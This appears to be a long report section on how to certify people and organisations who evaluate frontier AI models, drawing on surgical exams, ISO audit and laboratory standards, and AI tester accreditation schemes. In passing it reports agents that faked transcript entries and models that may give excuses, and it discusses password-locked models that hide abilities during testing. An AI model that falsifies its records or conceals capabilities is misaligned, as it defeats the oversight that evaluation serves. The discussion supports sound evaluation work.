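The 2001 study concerns a measurement that, like a capability score, is much more likely to come out too low than too high. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for a very long time when struck, with a "quality factor" of up to 400 million. For about 20 years nobody elsewhere measured more than about 50 million, partly because vibration easily leaks into the thread that holds the crystal. A team in Glasgow passed 100 million in 1999, after a Moscow physicist had worked with them. The team had been tempted to accept a figure once several runs agreed, but he made tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. Evaluators face much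 the same choice when they decide whether to stop elicitation.

### Deciding why a model failed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking challenges. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of those attempts were unusually long, and nearly all the model's messages were refusals, most of which it submitted as answers. Once someone had noticed this pattern, they could count the cases with a simple search.

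Other models were harder to interpret. They worked for a while, then output that the task was impossible or requested help, and stopped using their tools. One produced a long explanation that it lacked access to critical program files. An evaluator has to consider whether the files were really missing, whether the model had searched in the wrong place, or whether the explanation was an excuse for a problem it couldn't solve. The first would be a fault in the test, the second might disappear with a better prompt, and the third would be a real limit on the model's abilities. An experienced evaluator may suspect the right answer before being able to say why.

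Written rules can help evaluators classify failures. According to METR's 2024 guidelines, a failure may be easy to fix if the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that misclassifying failures can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) suggests that people can apply such rules consistently. Two people independently sorted 30 mistakes made by automatic graders into seven causes and agreed on 29. The researchers credit this agreement to defining the categories by observable behaviour. But both people knew whether the agent had succeeded in each case, and an evaluator trying to work out what a model can do doesn't have that information.

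The rules also need revising when models behave in new ways. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". But models refused in many other ways, especially across generations, so the researchers wrote fuller definitions and had a language model apply them. To write those definitions, someone first had to read the transcripts and recognise the refusals that the search had missed.

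### Watching the work

An examiner can see whether someone has a skill without putting it into words. A cyclist who can't explain balance can still show it by riding, and driving examiners watch people drive instead of asking them to describe it.

In Japan's exam for keyhole surgery, two judges assess an unedited video of an operation without knowing who performed it. *Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System* reports that 537 of 1,114 candidates passed over four years, and that those who passed had fewer complications than those who failed. The judges agreed poorly in the first year (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed more after they revised the criteria and met to discuss them.

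Other research links assessors' scores of surgical videos to patients' outcomes. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) found 12 studies that compared the two, and in 11 of them better scores went with better outcomes. In one of these, from 2013, complication rates were 5.2% for the surgeons rated most skilful and 14.5% for those rated least skilful.

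That strongly supports watching people work, though a link across a group doesn't mean a test can fairly pass or fail each person in it. A 2015 review of the most common surgical skills assessment, cited in *Assessment of suturing and scaling skills of periodontology and oral medicine residents*, found that it was suitable for feedback but lacked enough evidence for decisions such as certification. A US surgical board had already made a version of the assessment compulsory in 2014, according to *Nothing changes if nothing changes*.

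Driving tests show how unreliable a single observation can be. Baughan and Simpson studied this at 20 British test centres in late 1998, in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*. Of 366 candidates who took the test twice within a few days, 64% got the same result both times. If half of all candidates pass, random results would match 50% of the time. Some of the inconsistency may come from candidates driving better on one day than on another, but a certificate based on one test would still be unreliable.

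People may also behave differently when nobody is watching. TRL's *Equality in the driving test*, a study for the British government, notes that men pass the practical test more often than women but are more likely to have injury collisions when they start driving. An evaluator might likewise read transcripts carefully in an exam but skim them in the week before a release.

### Realistic tasks and skilled assessors

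Observing candidates works only if the exam includes the difficult part of the job. An examiner who shows candidates a page of transcript and asks what went wrong has already done part of it for them by choosing the page. In the institute's study, many of the 6,390 transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, and the evaluators had to find the important passages themselves. A realistic exam would give candidates a model, a partly broken test and several days, and would record everything they tried, for the same reason that Japan's surgeons submit unedited video.

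Assessors also need the skill they are examining. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) compared how 149 lay volunteers and two experienced surgeons rated videos of simulated prostate operations. The volunteers said they would trust the person in the video to operate on them in 49% of ratings of novices and 52% of ratings of the most experienced group. The two surgeons could tell these groups apart, though they couldn't reliably distinguish either from an intermediate group.

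Several earlier studies found that laypeople could identify the best and worst performers. Olsen and colleagues suggest this was because most of those studies used simple exercises and compared people of very different skill. Similarly, an official with a checklist could confirm that an evaluator had kept practice tasks separate from scored ones, but probably couldn't judge whether the evaluator was right to blame a failed attack on the prompt.

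Experts can disagree for reasons that training won't remove. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases, because they held different clinical principles. A panel of evaluators could have the same problem if its members disagree about how much an attacker's inexperience matters.

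An AI examiner would mark more consistently but not necessarily more accurately. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring 2,160 agent runs. A language model judging the same run twice gave the same verdict 98% of the time, but its verdicts matched the test's built-in scoring only 56% of the time.

### Methods change faster than exams

Even a realistic exam with good assessors goes out of date, because the tasks used to evaluate models keep changing. In 2019, the GLUE benchmark tested whether models could recognise grammatical sentences. In 2022, BIG-Bench included simple reasoning and code editing, and by 2025 evaluators were giving models long tasks in software engineering and scientific research.

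More recent changes have taken months. The UK institute's October 2025 study stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, but by March 2026 the institute had found that newer models needed far more on some tasks. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that most outside evaluators had tested models through an interface, without access to developers' live internal systems. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for evaluators to work inside their companies. Evaluators in this role must assess safeguards and staff practices as well as models.

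Established exams and standards change much more slowly:

| Exam or standard | Time to introduce or renew it |
|---|---|
| Japan's exam in keyhole surgery | Surgeons began using the technique in 1990, and the exam began in 2004 |
| British driving test with a sat nav | Research began in 2015, and the new test began in December 2017 |
| ISO standards | ISO reviews each standard at least every five years |
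| ISO management-system certificates | A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks |

The surgical dates come from *The skill qualification system for portal hypertension in Japan*, which says deaths and lawsuits prompted the exam. The driving dates come from DVSA's *Driving test changes 2017 impact evaluation research findings*, a report for the agency that runs the test. DVSA had good reasons to take its time, since it tried the new version with 4,300 learners and received 3,953 responses to a public consultation. An evaluation exam developed through the same process would probably test methods that evaluators had already abandoned.

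Certificates that last for years can also become outdated. In March 2024, METR's guidelines suggested GPT-4 as a reference model for evaluators to check their procedures on. Someone who earned a three-year certificate that month would still hold it at the end of 2026, even if they had never run a test with the larger budgets or stronger containment that newer models need.

Examiners can avoid some of this delay by updating the exam material without changing the rules. A driving examiner uses whatever traffic is on the road that day, and an evaluation examiner could use a recent model. Change in the field is therefore a stronger objection to fixed syllabuses and long-lasting certificates than to practical exams whose assessors keep their skills up to date.

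### Skills that outlast the tools

Another reply is that the most important skills hardly change. Evaluators still use the Wilson interval from 1927, and keeping practice tasks separate from scored ones is part of both METR's 2024 guidance and the international network's 2026 guidance. An examiner could test statistics, experimental design and record-keeping once and reasonably expect that knowledge to last for years.

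However, applying these principles to new models takes current knowledge. The usual formula for the error in a score assumes that attempts are independent, but the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 could affect one another's results. A statistician who didn't know about the board would have trusted the wrong error estimate. Saving the transcripts wouldn't have been enough either, because some of the agents faked entries in them.

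A long-lasting certificate in the basic principles would still be useful, because many bad evaluations violate those principles. It would show that someone could learn the current methods, but not that they had already learned them.

### Who examines the first examiners

The first examiners for a new exam haven't passed it themselves. Britain made driving tests compulsory in June 1935 with 250 examiners, and exempted anyone who had started driving before April 1934, according to The AA (2025), a motoring organisation. Someone had to choose those examiners by other means, probably including reputation and experience.

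The first examiners in model evaluation would have to come from a small group. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Many of the same organisations also write the field's guidance. Staff of the UK and US government institutes, METR and RAND helped write Dubois and colleagues' guide to reading transcripts, partly because much of the existing knowledge was in blog posts and internal reports. Publishing the guide lets newcomers learn from it and critics object to it, but an exam based on it would mostly test whether candidates work the way these organisations do.

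Some of an expert group's habits may be wrong. In Collins's laser study, one laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which at least one found impossibly difficult. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, with complete success. An examiner from the first laboratory might have failed the Americans for poor workmanship.

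Evaluators have also tended to reuse token limits. The worked example in Dubois and colleagues' guide, published in April 2026, had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens as the institute's 2025 study. An examiner accustomed to that limit might have marked down a candidate for using 20 times as many tokens, even on a task where the extra computation revealed a dangerous ability.

Collins describes a related problem, the "experimenters' regress". When scientists dispute a result, they want to rely on competently run experiments. But the usual sign of competence is getting the right result, and the scientists disagree about what that is.

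Capability tests partly avoid this problem. If one team reports that a model can't complete a task and a second team then gets the model to complete it without cheating, the first team missed something, whatever its reputation. If both teams fail, the model may be unable to do the task, or the teams may share a blind spot. Blind tests, in which the organiser knows the answer, could help to distinguish these cases. The circularity is therefore a reason to check examiners' judgements against something other than one another's opinions, not a reason to wait for perfect examiners.

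### Three questions for any scheme

Written answers can't show all of an evaluator's tacit skill, so a certification scheme should observe candidates doing real evaluation work. Candidates should have to find problems that nobody has pointed out to them, and people who can do the work themselves should judge the result.

As the work changes, the exam tasks, the assessors' skills and the certificates can each go out of date. Given how methods have changed recently, the tasks probably need updating at least once a year, and sooner after a major change. Tests of basic statistics could change less often.

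A high failure rate doesn't prove that an exam separates good evaluators from poor ones, because an exam that failed half its candidates at random would also have a high failure rate. Japan's surgical exam has better evidence, since the surgeons who passed had fewer complications. A certification scheme for evaluators can't wait for a catastrophe to reveal who missed a danger, so it needs to show that the people it certifies find more real problems, with fewer false alarms, than the people it rejects.

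## Auditing management systems under ISO/IEC 42006

One international scheme already checks the competence of people who assess AI companies, and experienced assessors watch them work before they qualify. It covers auditors of management systems, who check whether an organisation has suitable procedures for AI and follows them. Testing what a model can do is a different job, but a lawmaker looking for a ready-made qualification could easily confuse the two.

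### From the standard to the certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. According to Ireland's standards body, NSAI, an applicant has to define who is responsible for AI, assess risks, control its data and the changes it makes to its systems, and monitor incidents. The standard applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so it could cover a frontier developer or an evaluation firm that uses AI to read transcripts.

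A certification body audits an organisation and decides whether to issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements those rules with requirements for AI (ISO, 2025).

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, ANAB in the United States and NABCB in India, check the certification bodies. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a clause-by-clause checklist of both standards. For each requirement, the certification body names the document that meets it, and an assessor reviews the answer. Accreditation bodies also observe audits in progress, as UKAS was doing in 2025 in the UK, the United States, China and India.

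If the British certification body BSI certifies a developer, UKAS has assessed BSI and BSI has assessed the developer's procedures, but neither has to test the developer's model.

### What an auditor has to know

*ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) divides technical competence into generic and specific requirements. Under the generic requirements, the certification body must define what its staff need to know for each task, from planning an audit to reviewing the report. Under the specific requirements, every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, auditing and management systems, and the team as a whole must also know about machine learning, software development, risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system.

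ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to understand "the technical aspects of the activity to be audited", but it doesn't mention elicitation, threat modelling or the design of capability tests. A conscientious certification body could take the requirement to include model evaluation when the client is a frontier developer. But each certification body sets the required depth of knowledge itself, so another might require much less.

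Accreditation may not show whether a certification body is competent to audit a frontier developer. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) doesn't divide accreditation into sectors and leaves certification bodies to define their own technical areas. A body could earn accreditation by auditing banks and hospitals, then accept a frontier developer as a client, as long as it judged its own team competent.

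Each auditor must also have:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- four years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work related to AI;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- supervised experience from at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years;
- up-to-date knowledge, maintained through professional development and further audits.

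A person could meet the experience requirements without ever having tested a model. For example, five years managing data protection at a bank, the last of them overseeing a customer-service chatbot, could be enough when combined with the 24-hour course and three supervised information security audits. That may be reasonable preparation for checking whether a company follows its AI policy, but it would not help much in working out why a model failed a hacking task.

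Team leaders need experience of at least three audits of AI management systems, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three. Few people could have met that condition when the standard appeared, so until the end of 2027 audits under the information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, can count instead. This is a practical way to qualify the first team leaders, but some of them will have little experience of auditing AI.

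### Bringing in an evaluator as an expert

A certification body that lacks a skill can hire a technical expert. For an audit of a frontier developer, this could be someone who has run capability tests. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the expert advises the audit team but can't act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany them. The expert might point out that the token limit in a capability test was far too low, but the auditor would have to decide whether this breached a requirement of the management system standard.

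ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certification body from outsourcing its work on ISO/IEC 42001 to another organisation. That means the body could not hand part of the audit to METR, but it could hire a METR employee under an individual contract, which the general standard doesn't count as outsourcing.

The standards don't clearly agree on whether a technical expert's hours count towards the minimum length of an audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes them, while ISO/IEC 42006 states that its audit times cover the team and any technical experts on site. If the hours count, adding an expert in elicitation could leave the auditors with less time for everything else.

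### Calculating the length of an audit

The certification body starts with the client's role and the number of people involved in its AI work. NSAI then adjusts the result by percentages for factors such as the complexity of the AI systems, sensitive uses and reliance on outside suppliers.

The audit firm Sensiba publishes a table of starting times in Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* and attributes the figures to ISO/IEC 42006. A producer, in this table, is responsible for the whole process of designing, developing, testing and deploying an AI product. Four of its eight rows are:

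| People in AI work | Producer (auditor days) | User (auditor days) | Several roles (auditor days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose a developer has 90 people working full time on AI and 40 who spend half their time on it. Part-time work counts in proportion, so the headcount is 110. For a company of that size that both builds and uses models, the starting figure is 16 auditor days. If the certification body adds 25% because the models are complex and their uses sensitive, the audit takes 20 auditor days. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a yearly follow-up takes about a third as long, which here is roughly seven days.

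Two auditors would finish the initial audit, including the report, in ten working days. That is half the minimum the EU code suggests for most model tests, and the auditors have to cover the whole management system.

Larger clients also get less audit time per person. The smallest producers in the table have at most 10 people and get 5 days, while the largest have as many as 175 and get 13. Headcount is an imperfect measure of how much AI work there is to check. METR's three investigators at OpenAI had AI agents do most of their reading, and a headcount would not include the agents' work.

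### What the auditors look at

LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* describes how one certification body conducts its audits. In the first stage, which usually takes two days, the auditor reviews the client's documents, risk assessment and choice of controls, and interviews senior managers. In the second stage, the team checks whether staff follow the procedures by looking at records, talking to the people responsible and testing a sample of the controls.

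At an evaluation firm, an auditor might ask who approves a test before it starts and then look for the approvals in the records of several past tests. The auditor might also ask how staff respond to monitoring alerts and check how they handled the last one. A firm that couldn't produce these records would have to explain why.

But the auditor sees only a sample of the firm's work. Suppose the firm ran 50 tests last year and wrongly counted refusals as failures in five of them. An auditor who chose five tests at random would have a 58% chance of missing all the faulty ones. LRQA warns its clients that an audit can miss problems for this reason.

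An auditor who selects a faulty test for review may not recognise the fault. The second stage of the audit has to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". If the firm's procedure sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the record will show that staff followed it. To object, the auditor would have to know that newer models can need far more. LRQA does ask clients to show that their assessment of AI risks is appropriate, so a knowledgeable auditor could challenge the limit on that basis. But the records don't show what the model would have done with a larger budget, and someone would have to run the test again to find out.

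Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the team can't do an adequate audit without it, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. This rule is stricter than many evaluators' contracts, though the certification body decides what counts as adequate.

### The case for these audits

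Several of the July 2026 failures were management failures. An auditor could have asked the UK institute who had to reassess an accepted risk when a new model arrived. An auditor could also have asked OpenAI who could stop a run, and asked Anthropic how staff confirmed that a search of transcripts was complete. None of these questions requires skill in elicitation. An annual audit might have come too late to help, but preparing for one might have led someone to ask these questions earlier.

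A common standard also makes audits more consistent. When BSI (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in Britain, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It counted hundreds of UK firms offering AI assurance, many of which also develop AI. BSI sells certification and so benefits from stricter entry requirements, but buyers who can't judge an auditor's skill need some way to exclude the worst auditors.

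The impartiality rules are more detailed than most rules for model evaluators. A certification body can't advise a client on its AI management system, recommend specific solutions for its AI systems or carry out its internal audits. Someone who has advised the client on its management system can't take part in certifying it, normally for two years. The people who did the audit can't decide on the certificate.

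Applying all of these rules to evaluators would strictly ban them from giving advice, even though an evaluator who finds a weakness in a safeguard is often well placed to suggest a fix. The rules also leave the client free to choose its certification body and to object to individual auditors for valid reasons. A client that wants an easy audit can therefore look for a lenient certification body, and it is up to the accreditation body to detect this.

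### Who has been through the process

The accreditation network is new but working. By November 2025, UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, had accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). BSI (2026) announced in March that ANAB had accredited it too. UKAS has since accredited others, including LRQA and ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026). In 2025, UKAS listed seven certification bodies as close to accreditation and another 12 as applicants.

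Use of ISO/IEC 42006 is also spreading. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* programme lists it as a requirement for certification bodies, and NABCB aligned its criteria with it in April 2026. European standards bodies are considering whether to adopt it, and DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006:2026* (2026) states that the public consultation ends on 24 September.

Certified organisations include large technology and consulting companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024, eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. At the first follow-up audit, a year later, the auditors found no breach of the standard in what they examined, but the audit did not measure what the models behind those services can do. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own certificate in August and plans to share what it learned with clients facing the same questions.

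A certificate's usefulness depends on which activities it covers. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so a developer should find it hard to leave out its safety testing. But a certificate for a company's cloud services would reveal little about how another part of the company evaluates an unreleased model.

### Management-system certificates in other fields

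Certificates for older standards are very common. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 1,474,118 for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. The ISO 9001 figure was 837,978 a year earlier, and a rise that steep suggests that the counting method changed. The number of certificates doesn't show whether certified organisations do better work.

Some research suggests that certified companies do better business. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared companies in California that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The researchers matched the companies instead of assigning certificates at random, so better-run companies may have been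 more likely to seek certification. Business survival and growth are also very different outcomes from the accuracy of a safety test.

A quality-system audit can miss a dangerous product, as happened with breast implants made by the French company PIP. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone. The court held that a certification body in this role has no general duty to examine products or make surprise visits, but must act on evidence that a product may not meet the requirements.

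One scandal doesn't show how often such audits fail, and PIP deceived its auditors deliberately. But audits of AI management systems work similarly. Auditors normally agree dates with the client in advance, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 provides for unannounced visits mainly to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up a suspension. A developer could prepare good records for the visit even if its tests were weak.

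### Applying the three questions

There are three questions to ask of any certification scheme: whether its assessors observe real work, whether it keeps up with the field, and whether there is evidence that it identifies better practitioners.

The scheme assesses auditors well by having them observed at work. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a competent person must watch a new auditor conduct an audit, and the certification body must periodically observe each auditor on site afterwards. An evaluation scheme could copy this arrangement, but it would need to observe people evaluating models. The existing scheme observes management system audits, so an auditor could pass without finding a single fault in a model test.

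ISO/IEC 42006 only partly ensures that audits keep up with changes in AI. Auditors must maintain their knowledge and have recent auditing experience, but their required year of AI-related work can be from any period. The subjects in the standard are broad enough to stay relevant for years, partly because it doesn't specify the methods that change fastest. Even with yearly follow-up audits, a client's three-year certificate can fall behind testing methods that change within months.

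It is too early to answer the third question. The first UKAS accreditation is about a year old, and a useful study would have to compare certified and uncertified organisations on outcomes such as serious incidents or faults that outsiders find in their tests.

An evaluation firm could still use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show that it manages its own AI tools responsibly. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certified clients from putting the certification body's mark on laboratory test reports, so that nobody mistakes certification of the management system for approval of the test results. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers the competence of testing laboratories.

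## Accrediting testing organisations

ISO/IEC 17025 is for organisations that carry out tests, so it suits a frontier evaluator better than a management-system standard. ISO describes it as the international reference for laboratories that want to show they can deliver reliable results. Most accredited laboratories measure physical things, such as the amount of lead in drinking water, but some test the security of software. An AI evaluator could also apply for accreditation, but it would struggle to show that its methods measure what it claims they measure.

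### What a laboratory has to show

An accreditation body approves a laboratory only for particular tests, which make up its scope of accreditation. The certificate in UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017* must be read with a schedule that sets out this scope, and it depends on the laboratory's continued compliance. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's lecture *Overview of ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Standard*, the scope can include only tests that the laboratory performs with its own resources. A firm that always sent a model's biology answers to another company for grading therefore couldn't include that grading in its scope.

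The laboratory must also verify and validate its methods. Verification provides objective evidence that something meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that those requirements are adequate for the intended use. For example, a thermometer accurate to half a degree may meet its specification but be unsuitable for a process that needs accuracy to a tenth of a degree.

Laboratories have to estimate the uncertainty of their results. If they declare a pass or fail, they also need a decision rule, which sets out how they allow for that uncertainty. A laboratory also defines the competence each task requires and keeps records of staff training, supervision and authorisation. It might authorise someone to run a test but not to approve the report.

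Assessors from the accreditation body then read the records and may watch staff at work. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, lists this observation, called witnessing, as an assessment technique.

### Applying for one cyber test

Suppose a firm has 100 practice servers, each with a known weakness, and measures how many of them a model can break into. The firm wants UKAS or ANAB to accredit this test.

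The firm first defines the scope of its accreditation. An assessor could not check a scope as broad as "dangerous capabilities of frontier models". "Success rate of language models on server attacks, method 3.1" is narrow enough to check, but a customer could not infer from it whether the firm can test for biological risks.

Next, the firm writes down the method in enough detail for a trained colleague to repeat it. The servers, the token limit and the grader are easy to describe. Elicitation is harder, because the evaluator decides what to try next after reading how the model failed. The firm can set a minimum, such as three scaffolds and ten attempts per server, but two people following the same document could still get quite different scores.

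The application would probably fail at validation. A water laboratory can add a known amount of lead to clean water and check how much the method finds. The nearest equivalent in AI is a locked model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless it is given a password. The firm can use the password to measure the model's full ability. If the model breaks into 60 servers with the password, and staff get it into 45 without the password, the method has recovered 75% of the ability. But the locked model was trained to hide its ability in a particular way, and the method may recover much less from a new frontier model, whose full ability nobody knows.

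Even perfect recovery would validate the method only for measuring success on those 100 servers. If the firm's scores are meant to help judge whether a model could attack a real company, the firm also has to show that they predict success against defended networks. So far there is little evidence that such scores do, and even the UK institute's hardest practice network had no security team watching it.

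The firm would also have trouble estimating uncertainty. If a model breaks into 60 of the 100 servers, the standard error from the choice of servers is about 4.9 percentage points. If scores also typically vary by 6 points depending on which staff do the elicitation, the combined standard error is √(4.9² + 6²), or about 7.7 points, and the 95% interval widens from 50–70% to about 45–75%. To check the 6-point figure, several teams would have to test the same model independently. At the UK institute's average of about $10 a run, five teams could each attempt every server once for about $5,000, so staff time is probably a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

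The decision rule matters most when a score is close to a threshold. A model scoring just below the threshold would pass a rule based only on the score, but might fail one that requires the upper confidence limit to be below the threshold.

A firm can easily produce staff records showing that someone took a course and helped with two evaluations, but these may not prove much about their competence. It would be more convincing to have that person repeat a finished evaluation without seeing the result, and record whether they found as much as the original team.

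An assessor would learn much more from watching staff read the failed transcripts and decide what to change than from watching hours of automated runs. The accreditation body would need assessors who can follow that discussion, but many of the people with that ability work for developers or competing evaluators.

The firm might still get accredited if it claimed only to measure success on those 100 servers under stated conditions. Accreditation would be useful because an assessor would have checked the grader, the logs and the statistics. But a lawmaker who saw "accredited laboratory" on a reassuring report might conclude that the model was safe.

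With a shared standard method, firms would not each have to validate their own. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI systems. The standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare, but reproducible results can still be wrong. For example, if the standard set the token limit too low, every laboratory that followed it would underestimate the model's capabilities.

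The lack of standards has also affected British plans. One option is for UKAS to accredit firms that provide AI assurance. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountancy institute ICAEW, identifies dependence on global technical standards as this option's main drawback.

### The CREST and Singapore schemes

Two organisations have started to accredit AI testers against their own criteria. CREST is a non-profit that sets standards for cybersecurity firms. The AI Verify Foundation is a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

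| | CREST: Security Testing of AI | Singapore: AI Tester Accreditation Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2026 | Announced in May 2026; first firms named on 14 October |
| Scope | Security of systems that use generative AI | Safety, reliability and governance risks of generative AI applications |
| What assessors examine | Staff competence, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind conclusions | Specific testing services, track record, finances and capacity to deliver |
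| Entry condition | CREST's penetration testing accreditation, which a firm can apply for at the same time | A commitment to do business in Singapore |
| First firms | Capture The Bug, Cyberis Reply, CyberLab and Swarmnetics | AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan |

A penetration tester attacks a client's system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. For AI, CREST expects testers to examine the whole system, including its data sources, memory and connected tools (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Firms that aren't CREST members can also apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

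The first four firms were accredited within about 11 weeks of the launch. Accrediting a tester doesn't make the systems it tests secure, as Salivio (2026) points out in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*.

CREST has another accreditation with a similar name, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, which covers how a firm uses AI in its own work, not whether the firm can test a client's AI. Ten firms had received this accreditation by early September, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026), and none of them is among the four accredited to test AI systems.

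The Singapore programme followed a trial that tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Assessors compare a firm's testing services with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026) reports that assessors also look at the firm's finances and track record.

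Accreditation under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* covers a documented scope and set of risks, lasts 12 months, and doesn't guarantee that a system is safe. It also excludes risks from integration with third-party systems. If a travel company's AI agent books flights through an airline's website, a tester following CREST's standard should examine that connection, but Singapore's accreditation wouldn't cover a test of it. IMDA's chief executive said that firms receive recognition for specific testing competencies, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

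Both schemes cover AI applications and the systems around them, and neither is designed to establish whether a firm can measure a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. If a hospital uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, an accredited firm might test whether an attacker can make it reveal medical records, or whether it gives unreliable advice. A frontier evaluator would test whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, and doing so requires knowledge of virology and weapons.

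Some skills carry over to frontier models. A tester skilled at getting round an application's safeguards could help red-team a frontier model, and Singapore's new guide for testing agents recommends examining their actions as well as their final output. A developer could reasonably count either accreditation in a firm's favour for that kind of work, but neither proves that the firm is qualified to assess biological or chemical risk.

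### Common Criteria laboratories

The closest precedent for accrediting frontier evaluators is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A manufacturer pays a laboratory to check a product, such as a firewall, against stated security requirements. In the United States, a NIST programme accredits the laboratories, and a government scheme called NIAP oversees their evaluations.

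Another standard, ISO/IEC 19896, sets out what people doing this kind of work must know and be able to do. Part 3 covers Common Criteria evaluators and reviewers. Part 2, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 19896-2:2026* (2026), sets minimum knowledge and skills for people who test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data.

The two parts are separate because the tests are different, and each builds on existing standards for what to test and how. A committee could write a similar document for frontier AI evaluators and describe the statistical knowledge they need fairly precisely, but it would have no settled method for elicitation to refer to.

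Laboratories need continued checking even when standards are detailed. According to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP*, each laboratory must successfully complete a commercial evaluation every year under NIAP's oversight. NIAP gives the laboratory points for problems found in its work, and the total must stay below 12 over two years.

These points don't measure how consistent the laboratories are. NIAP can only give points for problems its reviewers notice, and a good laboratory that tests difficult products might collect more points than a weak one that tests easy ones. Several laboratories would have to evaluate the same product independently to show how often they disagree, and there is little public evidence on this.

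Older NIST documents show some practical difficulties with assessing laboratories. The checklist in NIST (2005) had assessors write "OK" beside anything they had "observed or verified", so the mark alone didn't show whether they had watched the work. NIST (2008) stopped requiring a proficiency test at about the same time as the on-site assessment because doing both took so many resources, though it still considered both critical.

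### Individual and team requirements

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, competent bodies must assess digital products before all the relevant product standards are ready. ENISA's *Technical Competence Requirements For CRA Notified Bodies* (2026) deals with this by separating what every evaluator must know from what the team must know collectively. Every evaluator needs to understand cybersecurity principles, common vulnerabilities and risk assessment. Knowledge of current technology and the type of product being assessed can be spread across the team. The lead evaluator must also be able to manage the evaluation and explain its findings.

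A different person reviews the report and decides whether the product meets the requirements. That person must be independent of the team and share much of its knowledge, but doesn't need to be able to carry out the tests. This may work less well for frontier models, because a reviewer who has never elicited a model's abilities might approve a report without realising that the team stopped too early.

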